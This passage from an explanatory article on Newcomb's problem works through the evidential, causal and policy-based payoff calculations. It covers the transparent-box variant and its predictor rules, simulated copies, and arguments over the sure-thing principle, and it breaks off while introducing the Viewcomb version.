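# Newcomb's Problem When the Prediction Is Visible or the Chooser Has Copies

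## The standard problem and three ways to judge a choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. You stand before two boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and you cannot see which. You may take only the large box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined you and forecast your choice. It put the million in the large box if it expected you to one-box and left it empty if it expected you to two-box. You know all of this except the forecast.

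The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. Philosophers have since studied two alterations. In one, you learn the prediction, or something about how the predictor made it, before you choose. In the other, the predictor works by running a copy of you, so your decision process happens more than once. Philosophers disagree about whether either alteration changes the right choice, and part of the disagreement is about what "right" means even in the original problem.

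### The set-up and its conditions

Write M for the million that the large box may hold and k for the thousand in the small box. Your winnings depend on your act and on the forecast:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing (large box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (large box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the large box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | M + k = $1,001,000 | k = $1,000 |

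Professional philosophers disagree about what to do. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 39.0% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.2% toward one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. (The figures sum to more than 100% because respondents could endorse several answers.) The percentages cover the 1,071 of 1,785 respondents who chose to answer. The rest skipped the question or did not feel familiar enough with it.

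The story leaves many details open, and some apparent disagreements arise because people have different versions in mind. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) lists thirteen conditions that he thinks a situation must meet to count as a Newcomb problem. Several matter for the calculations below. The predictor fills the boxes before you begin your final deliberation, and nobody can alter the contents afterwards, so nothing you then think or do causally affects them. You have ample time to reconsider any earlier view. You care only about the money, in proportion to the amount, and you will play only once, so you have no reputation to build.

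The predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that the forecast matches the choice, and it must be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. An overall success rate is not enough. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes, and that a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer, so all the one-boxers get nothing. Neal notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi read the accuracy requirement as an overall rate and concluded that the problem had no determinate solution. Defining R separately for each choice removes that difficulty.

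The problem also requires that, given your act, nothing else you know changes your probability that the forecast is correct. This condition is fairly demanding and easy to overlook. If the predictor is right about 90% of people, you might suspect that some unusual trait puts you among the other 10%, and the published accuracy would then be weak evidence about your own case. This is harder to believe if the predictor is right 99.99% of the time. The condition rules out such private evidence, along with any knowledge that would let you work out the forecast before choosing.

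### Evidential and causal values

In evidential decision theory (EDT), the best act is the one with the highest expected value conditional on your doing it, given all you know. Most philosophers in 1969 knew decision theory through Richard Jeffrey's version, which weights each payoff by your degree of belief that you will get it if you perform the act. *Preface to this edition* (Cambridge University Press, 2016) describes this background and presents Nozick's problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's rule and the dominance principle.

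To apply EDT, take each act in turn and ask how likely the large box is to be full, supposing that you perform that act. If you one-box, the predictor expected this with probability R, and the box is full. If you two-box, the box is full only if the predictor made a mistake, which has probability 1 - R. So:

- value of one-boxing = R × M + (1 - R) × 0 = RM
- value of two-boxing = (1 - R) × (M + k) + R × k = k + (1 - R)M

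One-boxing has the higher value when RM > k + (1 - R)M, which simplifies to R > 1/2 + k/(2M). With the usual sums the threshold is 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold is this low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the large box held only ten times as much as the small one, the threshold would rise to 0.55. At R = 0.9, a figure that several philosophers use, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing is worth $101,000.

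Nozick did not think that people's intuitions would match this formula at every level of accuracy. He presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes, although the formula gives $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing. Neal, who is a two-boxer in cases of this sort, thinks Nozick was wrong and that many people would still take one box. Neither offers data. With these payoffs, someone who one-boxes at 0.99 and two-boxes at 0.6 cannot be relying on the evidential calculation alone.

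Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that the best act is the one whose causal effects have the highest expected value. That you one-box may be excellent evidence that the large box is full, but on this view the evidence counts for nothing unless the act also helps to fill the box. The calculation therefore uses a single probability that the large box is full, the same for both acts. Call it q:

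- value of one-boxing = q × M
- value of two-boxing = q × (M + k) + (1 - q) × k = qM + k

Two-boxing is better by exactly k for every value of q. R does not appear in the comparison, so the result holds however reliable the predictor is. The payoff table also shows this, since the lower row exceeds the upper row by $1,000 in each column. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, and this is the dominance argument for taking both boxes.

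The table alone is not enough to justify taking both boxes, however. If the predictor watched you choose and only then decided whether to fill the large box, the same table would describe the payoffs and the lower row would still be $1,000 better in each column, but taking both boxes would cost you the million. Dominance is a good reason for an act only if the act doesn't influence which column is the actual one. The standard problem meets this requirement because the predictor makes the forecast before you choose.

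Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the difference between the two theories in the notation of causal inference. Let A be the act and U the resulting utility. An EDT agent picks the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a. A CDT agent picks the act that maximises E(U(a)), where U(a) is the utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act to a. You find U(a) by taking the equations that describe how each thing in the situation depends on the others and replacing only the equation for the act with the fixed value a. In the model Sjölander proposes for Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on earlier factors, such as the agent's background and way of deciding, and not on the act. Intervening on the act therefore doesn't change the forecast.

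Suppose R = 0.9 and you are quite sure that you will take both boxes. You then believe that the predictor probably foresaw this, so your q is 0.1 and you expect to win $101,000 under both CDT and EDT. The theories differ on how to evaluate the alternative, taking only one box. Under CDT, you hold q at 0.1 and conclude that leaving the small box behind would be worth $100,000. Under EDT, you suppose that you one-box, revise the probability of a full box to 0.9, and arrive at $900,000. The disagreement is over whether, when you consider an act that you do not expect to perform, you should also revise your opinion about a past event that the act cannot influence.

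### Judging the policy in advance

A third standard judges policies instead of individual acts. A policy is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to everything you might observe. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value, judged before you observe anything. In the standard problem, you observe nothing informative because the large box looks the same whether it is full or empty. Your policy therefore can't depend on what you observe, and the policies to compare are "one-box", "two-box" and mixtures of these.

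Someone whose policy is to one-box finds the large box full with probability R, so they expect RM. Someone whose policy is to two-box finds it full with probability 1 - R, so they expect k + (1 - R)M. These are the same as the evidential values, so one-boxing is again the best policy at any accuracy above 0.5005. Accordingly, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, say that EDT and ex ante policy optimisation recommend one-boxing, while CDT recommends two-boxing.

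Mixed policies cause a small complication. If the predictor were correct with probability R about each act even when you toss a coin to decide, a mixed policy would be worth something between the two pure policies, and nobody would gain by mixing. But a predictor who cannot foresee the coin may not be able to maintain that accuracy. Neal imagines a population in which half the people one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart but cannot foresee how anyone's randomising will turn out. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second, so it is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. A member of the first group who knows this can be certain that the large box is full. One-boxing with probability 0.8 is then worth M + 0.2k, or $1,000,200, which is more than a committed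 one-boxer can win.

Nozick ruled out this possibility by stipulating that the predictor leaves the large box empty for anyone it expects to randomise, so such a person can never win more than k. Neal sees no good reason for this restriction and mentions a gentler rule from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If the predictor expects you to one-box with probability p, it fills the large box with probability p. The value of your policy is then pM + (1 - p)k, which is highest at p = 1. Under either rule, always one-boxing is the best policy if the predictor is accurate enough.

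A more serious question is whether the forecast would follow your policy if you changed it. The calculation above assumes that it would, or at least that your having a policy is as good a guide to the forecast as your act is. Sjölander looks at a closely related matter. He asks how well a decision theory would perform if a policy-maker could get a whole population to adopt it, through education for example. In the notation used here, the average winnings under a theory are

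k × (probability of taking both boxes) + M × (1 - probability that the predictor expects two-boxing).

Followers of CDT take both boxes, while followers of EDT take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. The population does better under EDT if Δ is greater than k/M, which is 0.001 with the usual sums, and better under CDT if Δ is smaller.

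If the predictor keeps its accuracy R after the change, it predicts two-boxing with probability R in the CDT population and 1 - R in the EDT population. Then Δ = 2R - 1, so Δ exceeds k/M exactly when R exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as before. Suppose instead that the predictor looks only at age, sex and schooling, and that the new way of deciding changes none of these. Then Δ = 0, and the population taught to take both boxes is better off by $1,000 per person. The predictor may still have been very accurate before the intervention, if people's traits happened to correlate with their choices.

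So on a causal notion of ex ante optimisation, the case for one-boxing assumes that the predictor responds to your policy, or to something that would change along with it, and not merely to traits that tend to accompany it. Cooper and colleagues use what they call an EDT-like notion, on which a correlation between policy and prediction is enough. In most versions of the story, the predictor examines you closely enough for both notions to favour one-boxing. The term "ex ante optimal policy" below refers to policies evaluated with a predictor of that kind.

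### What counts as the correct choice

Calling an act correct can mean that it is the best act given what you now know, or that it is required by the policy that was best before you learned it. In everyday decisions the distinction seldom matters, because a sensible plan already takes account of what you might learn, and carrying it out is also the best thing to do when the time comes.

The standard problem already separates the two meanings for a follower of CDT. Suppose she could choose her policy before the examination, and her choice would influence what the predictor finds. CDT would then favour a policy of one-boxing, since adopting it would help cause the large box to be full. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, she can no longer influence their contents, and CDT favours taking both. Sjölander gives a general result that explains this gap. If agents have correct beliefs, and a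 decision theory affects their winnings only through the acts it leads them to perform, then a population does at least as well under CDT as under EDT. Newcomb's problem breaks the second condition, because a predictor who can detect how people decide uses that to fill the large box or leave it empty before anyone acts.

In the standard problem, for a follower of EDT, one-boxing is both the best act now and the act required by the best policy. When she reaches the boxes, she has learned nothing about the forecast since the outset, so the probability that the box is full, given that she one-boxes, is still R. The act therefore has the same value by either standard, and for the same reason.

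The agreement makes the standard problem a poor test of why someone one-boxes. One person may do it because the act is good news about the contents of the large box. Another may do it because one-boxing is part of the ex ante optimal policy and she accepts updateless decision theory, the view that you should always act as that policy prescribes, even after learning more. The two behave alike as long as the large box stays shut.

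Opening the large box, or making it transparent, removes the uncertainty about the prediction. Philosophers call this the transparent-box problem. Once you can see the million, the probability that the large box is full is 1 whichever act you are considering, so R drops out of the evidential calculation. R remains in the ex ante calculation, which you make before you look. The policy now needs one entry for seeing a full box and another for seeing an empty one. If you have only partial information, such as how the predictor works or some of what it knew about you, the probability of a full box may move away from R without reaching 0 or 1.

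Copies call a different premise into question, the dominance argument's assumption that your act does not influence what is in the large box. A copy here is another run of your decision process, either in a predictor's simulation or in another person. If the predictor made its forecast by simulating you, and you cannot tell whether you are the simulation, your choice may be what causes the predictor to fill the box, and a causal decision theorist has to take this into account. How much weight to give this possibility depends on how probable you think it is that you are the simulated chooser and not the one who will collect the money. Philosophers call this probability a self-locating credence because it concerns your own place in the world, which you could be unsure of even if you knew every other fact about the set-up. Cooper and colleagues ask which self-locating credences would make CDT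 agree with the ex ante optimal policy, and prove that under certain conditions some reasonable ones do.

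## Seeing the prediction before choosing

The transparent-box problem is meant to differ from the standard one only in what you know when you choose, but it is hard to change that alone. In the standard problem you make a single choice, so the predictor has only that choice to predict. When you can see the contents, you might choose one way if you find a million and another if you find nothing. A full description of the problem has to include which of these choices the predictor responds to, and the best policy depends on this detail.

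### How the problem developed

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, kept the large box opaque, but you take whatever is in it and learn what it is before deciding whether to take the thousand as well. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats this as a transparent-box problem, since all that matters is that you know the contents before you decide about the thousand.

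Greene also gives a version without boxes, adapted from one by the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday, a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. On Friday, he put a million dollars in your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. In the visible version, he tells you whether he made the deposit before you answer. (Some older discussions use "transparency" for something else. Greene points out that Broome, Gauthier and Parfit apply the word to people whose choices others can predict.)

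Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, used smaller sums, $10 and $1, and a predictor who rewards people for taking only the large box even after seeing what is in both. He called such people insane. He expected followers of both CDT and EDT to find the large box empty every time and leave with $1.

These descriptions leave out what the predictor does when someone's choice depends on what they see. In *Good and Real*, Drescher's (2006) predictor works out what you would do if you saw the million. It fills the large box if you would leave the thousand behind and leaves it empty otherwise. What you would do on seeing an empty box doesn't affect its decision.

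Several later discussions use the same condition. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), for instance, the large box is full if and only if the predictor expected you to one-box "upon seeing it". *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, compares this set-up to Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver finds you stranded in the desert and rescues you only if he predicts that you will pay him once you are in town. What you would do if he left you there doesn't affect his decision.

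### Three rules for filling the large box

The possible rules include these three:

- **Actual-choice rule:** the large box is full if and only if the predictor expects that you will in fact one-box.
- **Drescher's rule:** the large box is full if and only if the predictor expects that you would one-box on seeing it full.
- **Strict rule:** the large box is full if and only if the predictor expects that you would one-box whatever you saw.

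In the standard problem, the three rules are equivalent because a full box and an empty one look the same to you. They are no longer equivalent when you can see inside.

Leaving randomising aside, there are four possible policies. You could always one-box or always two-box. You could also match the box, taking one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty, so that you do what its contents suggest the predictor expected. Or you could oppose it, taking both boxes if the large box is full and only the large box if it is empty. With a perfect predictor, the results are:

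| Policy | Actual-choice rule | Drescher's rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Full: $1,000,000 | Full: $1,000,000 | Full: $1,000,000 |
| Match (one if full, two if empty) | Full: $1,000,000, or empty: $1,000 | Full: $1,000,000 | Empty: $1,000 |
| Always two-box | Empty: $1,000 | Empty: $1,000 | Empty: $1,000 |
| Oppose (two if full, one if empty) | No correct forecast exists | Empty: $0 | Empty: $0 |

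We fill in the column for the actual-choice rule by checking, for each possible content of the large box, whether the resulting choice agrees with the forecast. If someone always one-boxes, the forecast is right when the box is full and wrong when it is empty, so a perfect predictor must fill it. By the same reasoning, the box must be empty for someone who always two-boxes.

If someone one-boxes when she sees the million and two-boxes when she sees an empty box, either prediction would come true. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't determine which prediction the predictor makes, although the difference is worth $999,000 to her. The problem has to specify something more, such as what the predictor does by default when either prediction would be correct.

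The other two columns are simpler. Under Drescher's rule, you look only at what the person would do on seeing a full box. Under the strict rule, you also look at what she would do on seeing an empty box, and you fill the box only if she would one-box in both cases.

Matching earns the million under Drescher's rule but only $1,000 under the strict rule. So two people who disagree about whether it is wise to take the thousand when the large box is empty may have different rules in mind. Under the strict rule, someone who always one-boxes gets the million partly because she would leave with nothing if she found the large box empty, though this never happens with a perfect predictor.

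### Whether such a predictor could exist

One objection to the transparent-box problem is that it is incoherent, because anyone could prove the predictor wrong by looking in the large box, working out what the predictor expected, and doing the opposite.

This is a sound objection to the actual-choice rule. Arbital also points out that no predictor can follow this rule for every possible agent. More information or computing power wouldn't help. Even a predictor that understood an opposer completely, and knew that she would two-box if the box were full and one-box if it were empty, could not forecast her choice correctly. The rule requires a fixed point, which is a content for the box that leads the agent to make the choice it represents. The two constant policies have one fixed point each, matching has two, and opposing has none.

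It is also not enough to say that the predictor is merely very good. An opposer makes every prediction about her false, so the predictor's accuracy for her is zero. It could still be right about 99% of a population with very few opposers. But if you were thinking of opposing the prediction yourself, you couldn't apply that 99% to your own case.

A predictor who only has to get the probabilities right can cope with an opposer. Take Aaronson's rule, which sets the probability of a full box equal to the probability that you will one-box. Suppose you one-box with probability f if the box is full and e if it is empty. If the predictor fills the box with probability q, you one-box with probability qf + (1 - q)e. Setting this equal to q gives

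q = e / (1 - f + e),

provided that you don't simply match the box. For an opposer, f = 0 and e = 1, so q = 1/2. The box is full half the time and she one-boxes half the time. The frequencies agree, even though on every single occasion she does the opposite of what the contents suggest. (For someone who matches, f = 1 and e = 0, and every value of q works.)

Drescher's rule and the strict rule avoid the difficulty without probabilities. Under both, the predictor forecasts what you would do given a particular observation, and that stays the same whether it then fills the box or leaves it empty. Under Drescher's rule, it correctly foresees that an opposer would take both boxes if she saw the million. It therefore leaves the large box empty, and she takes only that box and gets nothing. Her choice doesn't contradict the forecast, which covered only what she would do if she saw the million.

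The drawback of this solution is that some forecasts concern choices that nobody makes. If you find the large box empty under Drescher's rule, you never show what you would have done with a full one. On Drescher's account, there is still a fact about what a person in your physical state would do if presented with the million, and the predictor can discover it. The story requires little more than dispositions of this sort, which many people think they have. But the forecasts are harder to check than in the standard problem, where the predictor's record covers everyone who has played.

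In Arbital's version, everyone who has seen a full box so far has one-boxed, while some of those who saw an empty box were indignant. Arbital suggests that the indignant people are probably wrong about what they would have done, given the predictor's accuracy in the cases that anyone can test. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a predictor who filled the box only for the most obvious one-boxers would have an equally clean record among people who saw a full box, even though many of the complaints would be justified.

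The record also depends on who plays. Suppose that only 100 people in 10,000 would one-box on seeing a full box, and that the predictor is right about 99% of each group. It fills the box for 99 of the 100 and, by mistake, for 99 of the other 9,900, who take both boxes. So half of the people who see the million also take the thousand. If the population were evenly split, only 1% of those who saw the million would do so. For these rules, R therefore has to mean the probability that the forecast about your dispositions is right, and you can't infer it from the choices of people who saw full boxes.

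A perfect predictor raises another problem, which Drescher's rule doesn't solve. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* describes such a predictor. If you face it and see the million, you will one-box, so taking both boxes is incompatible with what you already know. EDT evaluates taking both boxes by conditioning on your doing so, and if this has probability zero, the usual formula for conditional probability gives no answer. CDT is less affected, since it evaluates the result of an intervention on your act. Still, if you are sure of the set-up and see the full box, you can't regard both acts as things you might really do.

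Arbital avoids this by making the predictor fallible, and suggests that it is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. Taking both boxes after seeing the million is then unusual but possible, and would mean the predictor had made a mistake about you.

Arbital also notes, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota, that the predictor would have to foresee whatever your choice depends on. Suppose you have until the evening to choose, and you decide to one-box if and only if the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, finishes the day higher. If you see a full box, the predictor must have expected the index to rise, and you can buy options that will pay off if it does. You could make more from the options than the million in the box. An empty box suggests that the index will fall, but only if your trades don't affect it and you would have adopted the same plan on seeing a full box.

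This plan works only if the predictor can foresee the stock market. Once you had tied your choice to share prices, a predictor that had studied only your character could predict it no better than anyone else. So saying that the predictor is 99% accurate about you whatever policy you adopt is a much stronger claim than saying it is 99% accurate about people who simply make up their minds.

The transparent-box problem may not count as a Newcomb problem. Neal requires participants to know everything about the set-up except the prediction, which excludes visible boxes. He also requires the forecast to be equally likely to be correct whichever act you perform, and the transparent-box problem fails this requirement too. Under the actual-choice rule, if you see a million, the forecast is certain to be correct if you one-box and certain to be wrong if you two-box. This is a reason to treat the problem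 separately from the standard one, but it doesn't make it incoherent.

### Average winnings when the predictor makes mistakes

Suppose that the predictor's forecast is wrong 1% of the time, whichever policy you have. Under Drescher's rule, this means that it is wrong about what you would do on seeing a full box. Under the strict rule, it means that it is wrong about whether you would one-box in both situations. The actual-choice rule drops out here, since no predictor could be 99% accurate about an opposer. The average winnings are:

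| Policy | Drescher's rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Match (one if full, two if empty) | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Oppose (two if full, one if empty) | $10,010 | $10,010 |

Under Drescher's rule, someone who matches the box finds a million 99% of the time and leaves the thousand. The other 1% of the time, she finds the large box empty and takes the thousand. Her average is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Someone who always one-boxes also leaves the thousand when the large box is empty, so she averages $10 less.

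Someone who always two-boxes finds the large box empty 99% of the time and takes $1,000. The other 1% of the time, the predictor has filled the box by mistake and she takes $1,001,000. Her average is $990 + $10,010 = $11,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) has the same formula for a two-boxer under Drescher's rule. Agents in that paper always take the thousand when they find the large box empty, so it compares only matching and always two-boxing.

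Under the strict rule, the predictor tries to leave the box empty for anyone who matches. Someone who matches therefore finds a million only when the predictor makes a mistake, and averages 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. This is $10 less than she would average by always two-boxing, because she leaves the thousand when she sees a million.

More generally, under Drescher's rule, matching is worth RM + (1 - R)k and always two-boxing is worth k + (1 - R)M. Matching is better if R exceeds M/(2M - k), which is about 0.50025 with the usual sums. Under the strict rule, always one-boxing is better than always two-boxing if R exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as in the standard problem. Under both rules, the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance.

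The figures for the strict rule depend on how the mistakes arise. Suppose instead that the predictor separately forecasts what you would do on seeing the box full and on seeing it empty, with an independent 1% chance of error in each forecast. Someone who always one-boxes then finds the box full only if both forecasts are right, which has probability 0.9801, so she averages $980,100. Someone who always two-boxes gets the million only if both forecasts are wrong, and averages $1,100. Always one-boxing is still the best policy by a wide margin.

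So under both rules, the ex ante optimal policy includes one-boxing when the box is full. When the box is empty, the best policy under Drescher's rule is to take the thousand, but under the strict rule it is to leave the thousand and get nothing. With a 99% accurate predictor, this happens to one in a hundred people who follow the strict rule's policy. Updateless decision theory recommends sticking to the policy in either case, but CDT and EDT do not.

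### The verdicts of CDT and EDT on a visible box

Once you see $1,000,000 in the large box, R no longer matters to the EDT calculation. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. If you see that the box is empty, one-boxing is worth $0 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. EDT favours two-boxing by $1,000 in both cases.

In the standard problem with R = 0.99, EDT favoured one-boxing by $990,000 to $11,000, because one-boxing was strong evidence that the large box was full. Here it is no longer evidence of that, since you already know what is in the box. If you imagine taking both boxes after seeing the million, you should conclude that the predictor has made its first mistake, as Arbital puts it, rather than that the box is empty.

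This assumes that you see the box's contents correctly. Suppose that an empty box looks full to one viewer in a million. Among people who would take both boxes on seeing the $1,000,000, a predictor with R = 0.99 fills the box by mistake for about 1 in 100, while about 1 in 1,000,000 sees money that isn't there. If you take both boxes, the probability that the money you see is an illusion is therefore about 1 in 10,000. This makes one-boxing better news by about $100, which is less than the extra $1,000 you get by taking both.

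If the predictor made a mistake about only one person in a million, a mistake and an illusion would be about equally likely explanations for why a two-boxer sees a million, and EDT would instead favour leaving the thousand. The usual claim that EDT recommends two-boxing when the contents are visible therefore holds only if you are much surer of what you see than of the prediction.

CDT reaches its verdict more directly, because it already favoured two-boxing by $1,000 for every probability q that the large box was full, and looking inside only sets q to 1 or 0. Gibbard and Harper defended two-boxing in the standard problem by arguing that the agent knows he would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) quotes this argument and rejects it, holding that a rational person's choice has to cohere with the psychological make-up that the predictor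 examined. On this view, if someone who one-boxed and won the million had taken both boxes instead, the large box would have been empty.

They make this argument about a closed box. To apply it to an open one, you would have to look at a million dollars and believe that it wouldn't be there if you were going to take the thousand. Some decision theories accept claims of this kind, but they are much harder to accept about money you can count or, as in Gibbard and Harper's version, already have in your hands. A causal decision theorist holds the contents fixed when she considers taking both boxes, and here she can see them.

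CDT and EDT can still disagree after the chooser learns the prediction. Arntzenius describes a series of baseball games in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win it. The Red Sox bet pays more if you are going to win and costs less if you are going to lose. A follower of EDT therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game.

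A follower of CDT who has no opinion about which bet she will place, as Arntzenius assumes, bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents on average. The predictor has told her whether her bet will match the result, but not what the result will be, so the result still varies with the bet in the EDT calculation. In the transparent-box problem, you learn the state of the world itself, so your act gives you no further evidence about it.

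Arntzenius used both examples to answer a well-known complaint against CDT. In the standard problem, one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000, so one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so clever. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that two-boxers never had the chance to take the million, because the predictor had reserved it for irrational people. With visible boxes, followers of EDT face the same complaint. Under Drescher's rule with a 1% error, they average $11,000, as followers of CDT do, while people who match the box average $990,010. So if average winnings refute CDT in the standard problem, they seem to refute EDT as well.

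According to Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that a theory should be judged by the winnings that are foreseeable given the agent's evidence when she chooses. If you can see that the large box is empty, a million isn't a foreseeable result of anything you might do, so you haven't passed up a million. Schwarz objects that this judges decision theories by the expected values that EDT itself uses. The complaint about money was supposed to support EDT independently, but on this reading it presupposes the theory.

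Schwarz himself thinks it is fair to compare winnings only between people who face the same choice. Someone who sees a million and a thousand doesn't face the same choice as someone who sees nothing and a thousand. He compares the situation to a dinner at which the host offers supporters of CDT a fine menu and supporters of EDT rotten meat or stale bread. The supporters of CDT eat better, but not because they chose better from their menu. He admits that he has no neutral justification for grouping choices this way, but thinks his opponents have none for their groupings either.

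Greene traces the disagreement to people making two different comparisons, both of which are correct. If you compare acts and hold the contents of the large box fixed, taking both boxes is always $1,000 better. If you compare ways of deciding and let the predictor respond to them, people who would leave the thousand beside a visible million do better, by an average of $979,010 under Drescher's rule with a 1% error.

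## Should learning what is in the box change your choice?

Under both CDT and EDT, you should take both boxes once you can see inside the large one. Two-boxers have used this agreement to argue for taking both in the original problem, where the box stays shut. They reason that if you would take both boxes whether you saw a million or nothing, it shouldn't matter that you haven't looked.

### An argument from what you would learn

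The argument has three premises:

1. If you saw a million in the large box, you should take both boxes.
2. If you saw that the large box was empty, you should take both boxes.
3. If an act would be right whatever you learned, it is right before you learn it.

The large box is either full or empty, so you should take both boxes without looking.

All three premises hold under CDT. Under EDT, the two premises about an open box hold, but premise 3, which extends their verdicts to a closed box, does not. Premise 1 fails under updateless decision theory, as long as the prediction covered what you would do on seeing a million.

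Suppose that condition fails because the predictor considered only what you would do with the box shut, and a rare gust of wind then lifts the lid. The best policy would have been to one-box if the lid stayed down and take both boxes if it came off, since taking the thousand in the second case doesn't affect the forecast. Against this predictor, an updateless agent accepts premises 1 and 2 but, like a follower of EDT, rejects premise 3.

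Nozick made the argument more vivid by imagining a friend who can see into the large box from the other side. Schwarz sets out the reasoning in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*. Whatever the friend sees, she would advise you to take both boxes, and you should do what a better-informed friend advises. You have no such friend in the original problem, but you don't need one because you already know what she would say.

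Schwarz was writing about Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book defending EDT. Ahmed agrees that two-boxing is best given the chooser's situation, but he thinks this "looks beside the point" (quoted in *Why ain'cha rich?*). He thinks what matters is how well people with your information do, and you don't have the friend's information.

An evidentialist can apply this to the friend. She knows what is in the box, so she compares the two acts with the contents fixed, but you don't know the contents, and your act is evidence about them. Suppose there are 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers, each with a friend behind the box, and R is 0.99. Then 100 friends see a million, and 99 of them watch the chooser ignore their advice. The other 100 see an empty box, and 99 of them watch the chooser follow their advice. If you follow the advice, your friend is probably looking at an empty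 box.

Two-boxers reply that this is no reason to ignore her. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, quote Lewis's complaint that evidentialists follow an irrational policy of "managing the news" about matters they cannot control. The friend is meant to make this complaint hard to resist, since she shares your aims and knows everything you know, as well as what is in the box.

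*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short philosophical play, makes the friend a character. Professor Evidentia wants a visitor, Ms. Neutra, to suffer as few electric shocks as possible. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra today. It gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that Evidentia wouldn't, and none if it predicted that she would. Evidentia therefore reaches for her stun gun, since one shock in total is better than twenty. Neutra, who remembers last week, begs her not to. Evidentia admits that Neutra has the same goal and strictly more evidence, but doesn't change her mind. When Neutra tries to tell her what happened last week, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears. Learning whether Neutra was shocked would persuade Evidentia to put the gun down whatever the answer, and the device would probably have foreseen that and given Neutra the twenty shocks.

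Most readers will side with Neutra. But the play also has a follower of CDT who keeps touching electrical outlets and getting shocked. Each outlet has predicted whether he will touch it, and if it predicted that he will, he would get a slightly worse shock by not touching it. Elga thinks the two professors face essentially the same choice, so a reader who finds both of them absurd is probably reacting to irrelevant details of the story in at least one case. He concludes that defenders of either theory should explain why its verdict seems so wrong to other people.

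### When the sure-thing principle fails

Premise 3 is a version of the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made part of the foundations of decision theory in the 1950s. Under this principle, if you would prefer one act to another whether you learned that something was true or that it was false, you should prefer that act before you find out.

Nobody accepts this without restriction. Suppose a student is deciding whether to spend the weekend studying for an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she would rather have the weekend free. It doesn't follow that she shouldn't study, because studying makes her more likely to pass.

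In the EDT calculation, two-boxing yields k more than one-boxing whether the box is full or empty. Its expected value would also be k higher if the probability of a full box were the same given either act. But with R = 0.99, that probability is 0.01 given two-boxing and 0.99 given one-boxing. The difference of 0.98 is worth $980,000 in expected value, far more than the extra $1,000 from two-boxing.

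So a follower of EDT applies the principle only when her acts are not evidence about the state of the world, while a follower of CDT applies it only when her acts do not influence that state. Both can explain the student's mistake, since studying causes passing and is also evidence of it. In Newcomb's problem the act is evidence without being a cause, so only the follower of CDT applies the principle. The three-premise argument therefore can't settle the dispute by itself, because applying premise 3 to the shut box already assumes that evidence without influence doesn't matter.

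There may be independent reasons to want the premise, however. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision, and that EDT breaks a principle of this kind while standard CDT does not. A one-boxer who follows EDT can foresee that as soon as she learns what was in the large box, whatever it was, she will wish she had taken the thousand too.

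Both theories face problems here. In a later post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz describes two puzzles in which CDT also appears to violate attractive principles about choices made over time. Some two-boxers have also given up the dominance reasoning. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and instead defend two-boxing from a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to an act's actual value. If they are right, the usual argument for taking both boxes fails even though its conclusion is true.

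### Paying not to look

Someone who rejects premise 3 may be willing to pay to stay ignorant. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells (2019) describes a version he calls Viewcomb. The predictor has forecast whether you will one-box or two-box and filled the boxes accordingly. You may look inside the large box for free, but must pay a fee to choose without looking.

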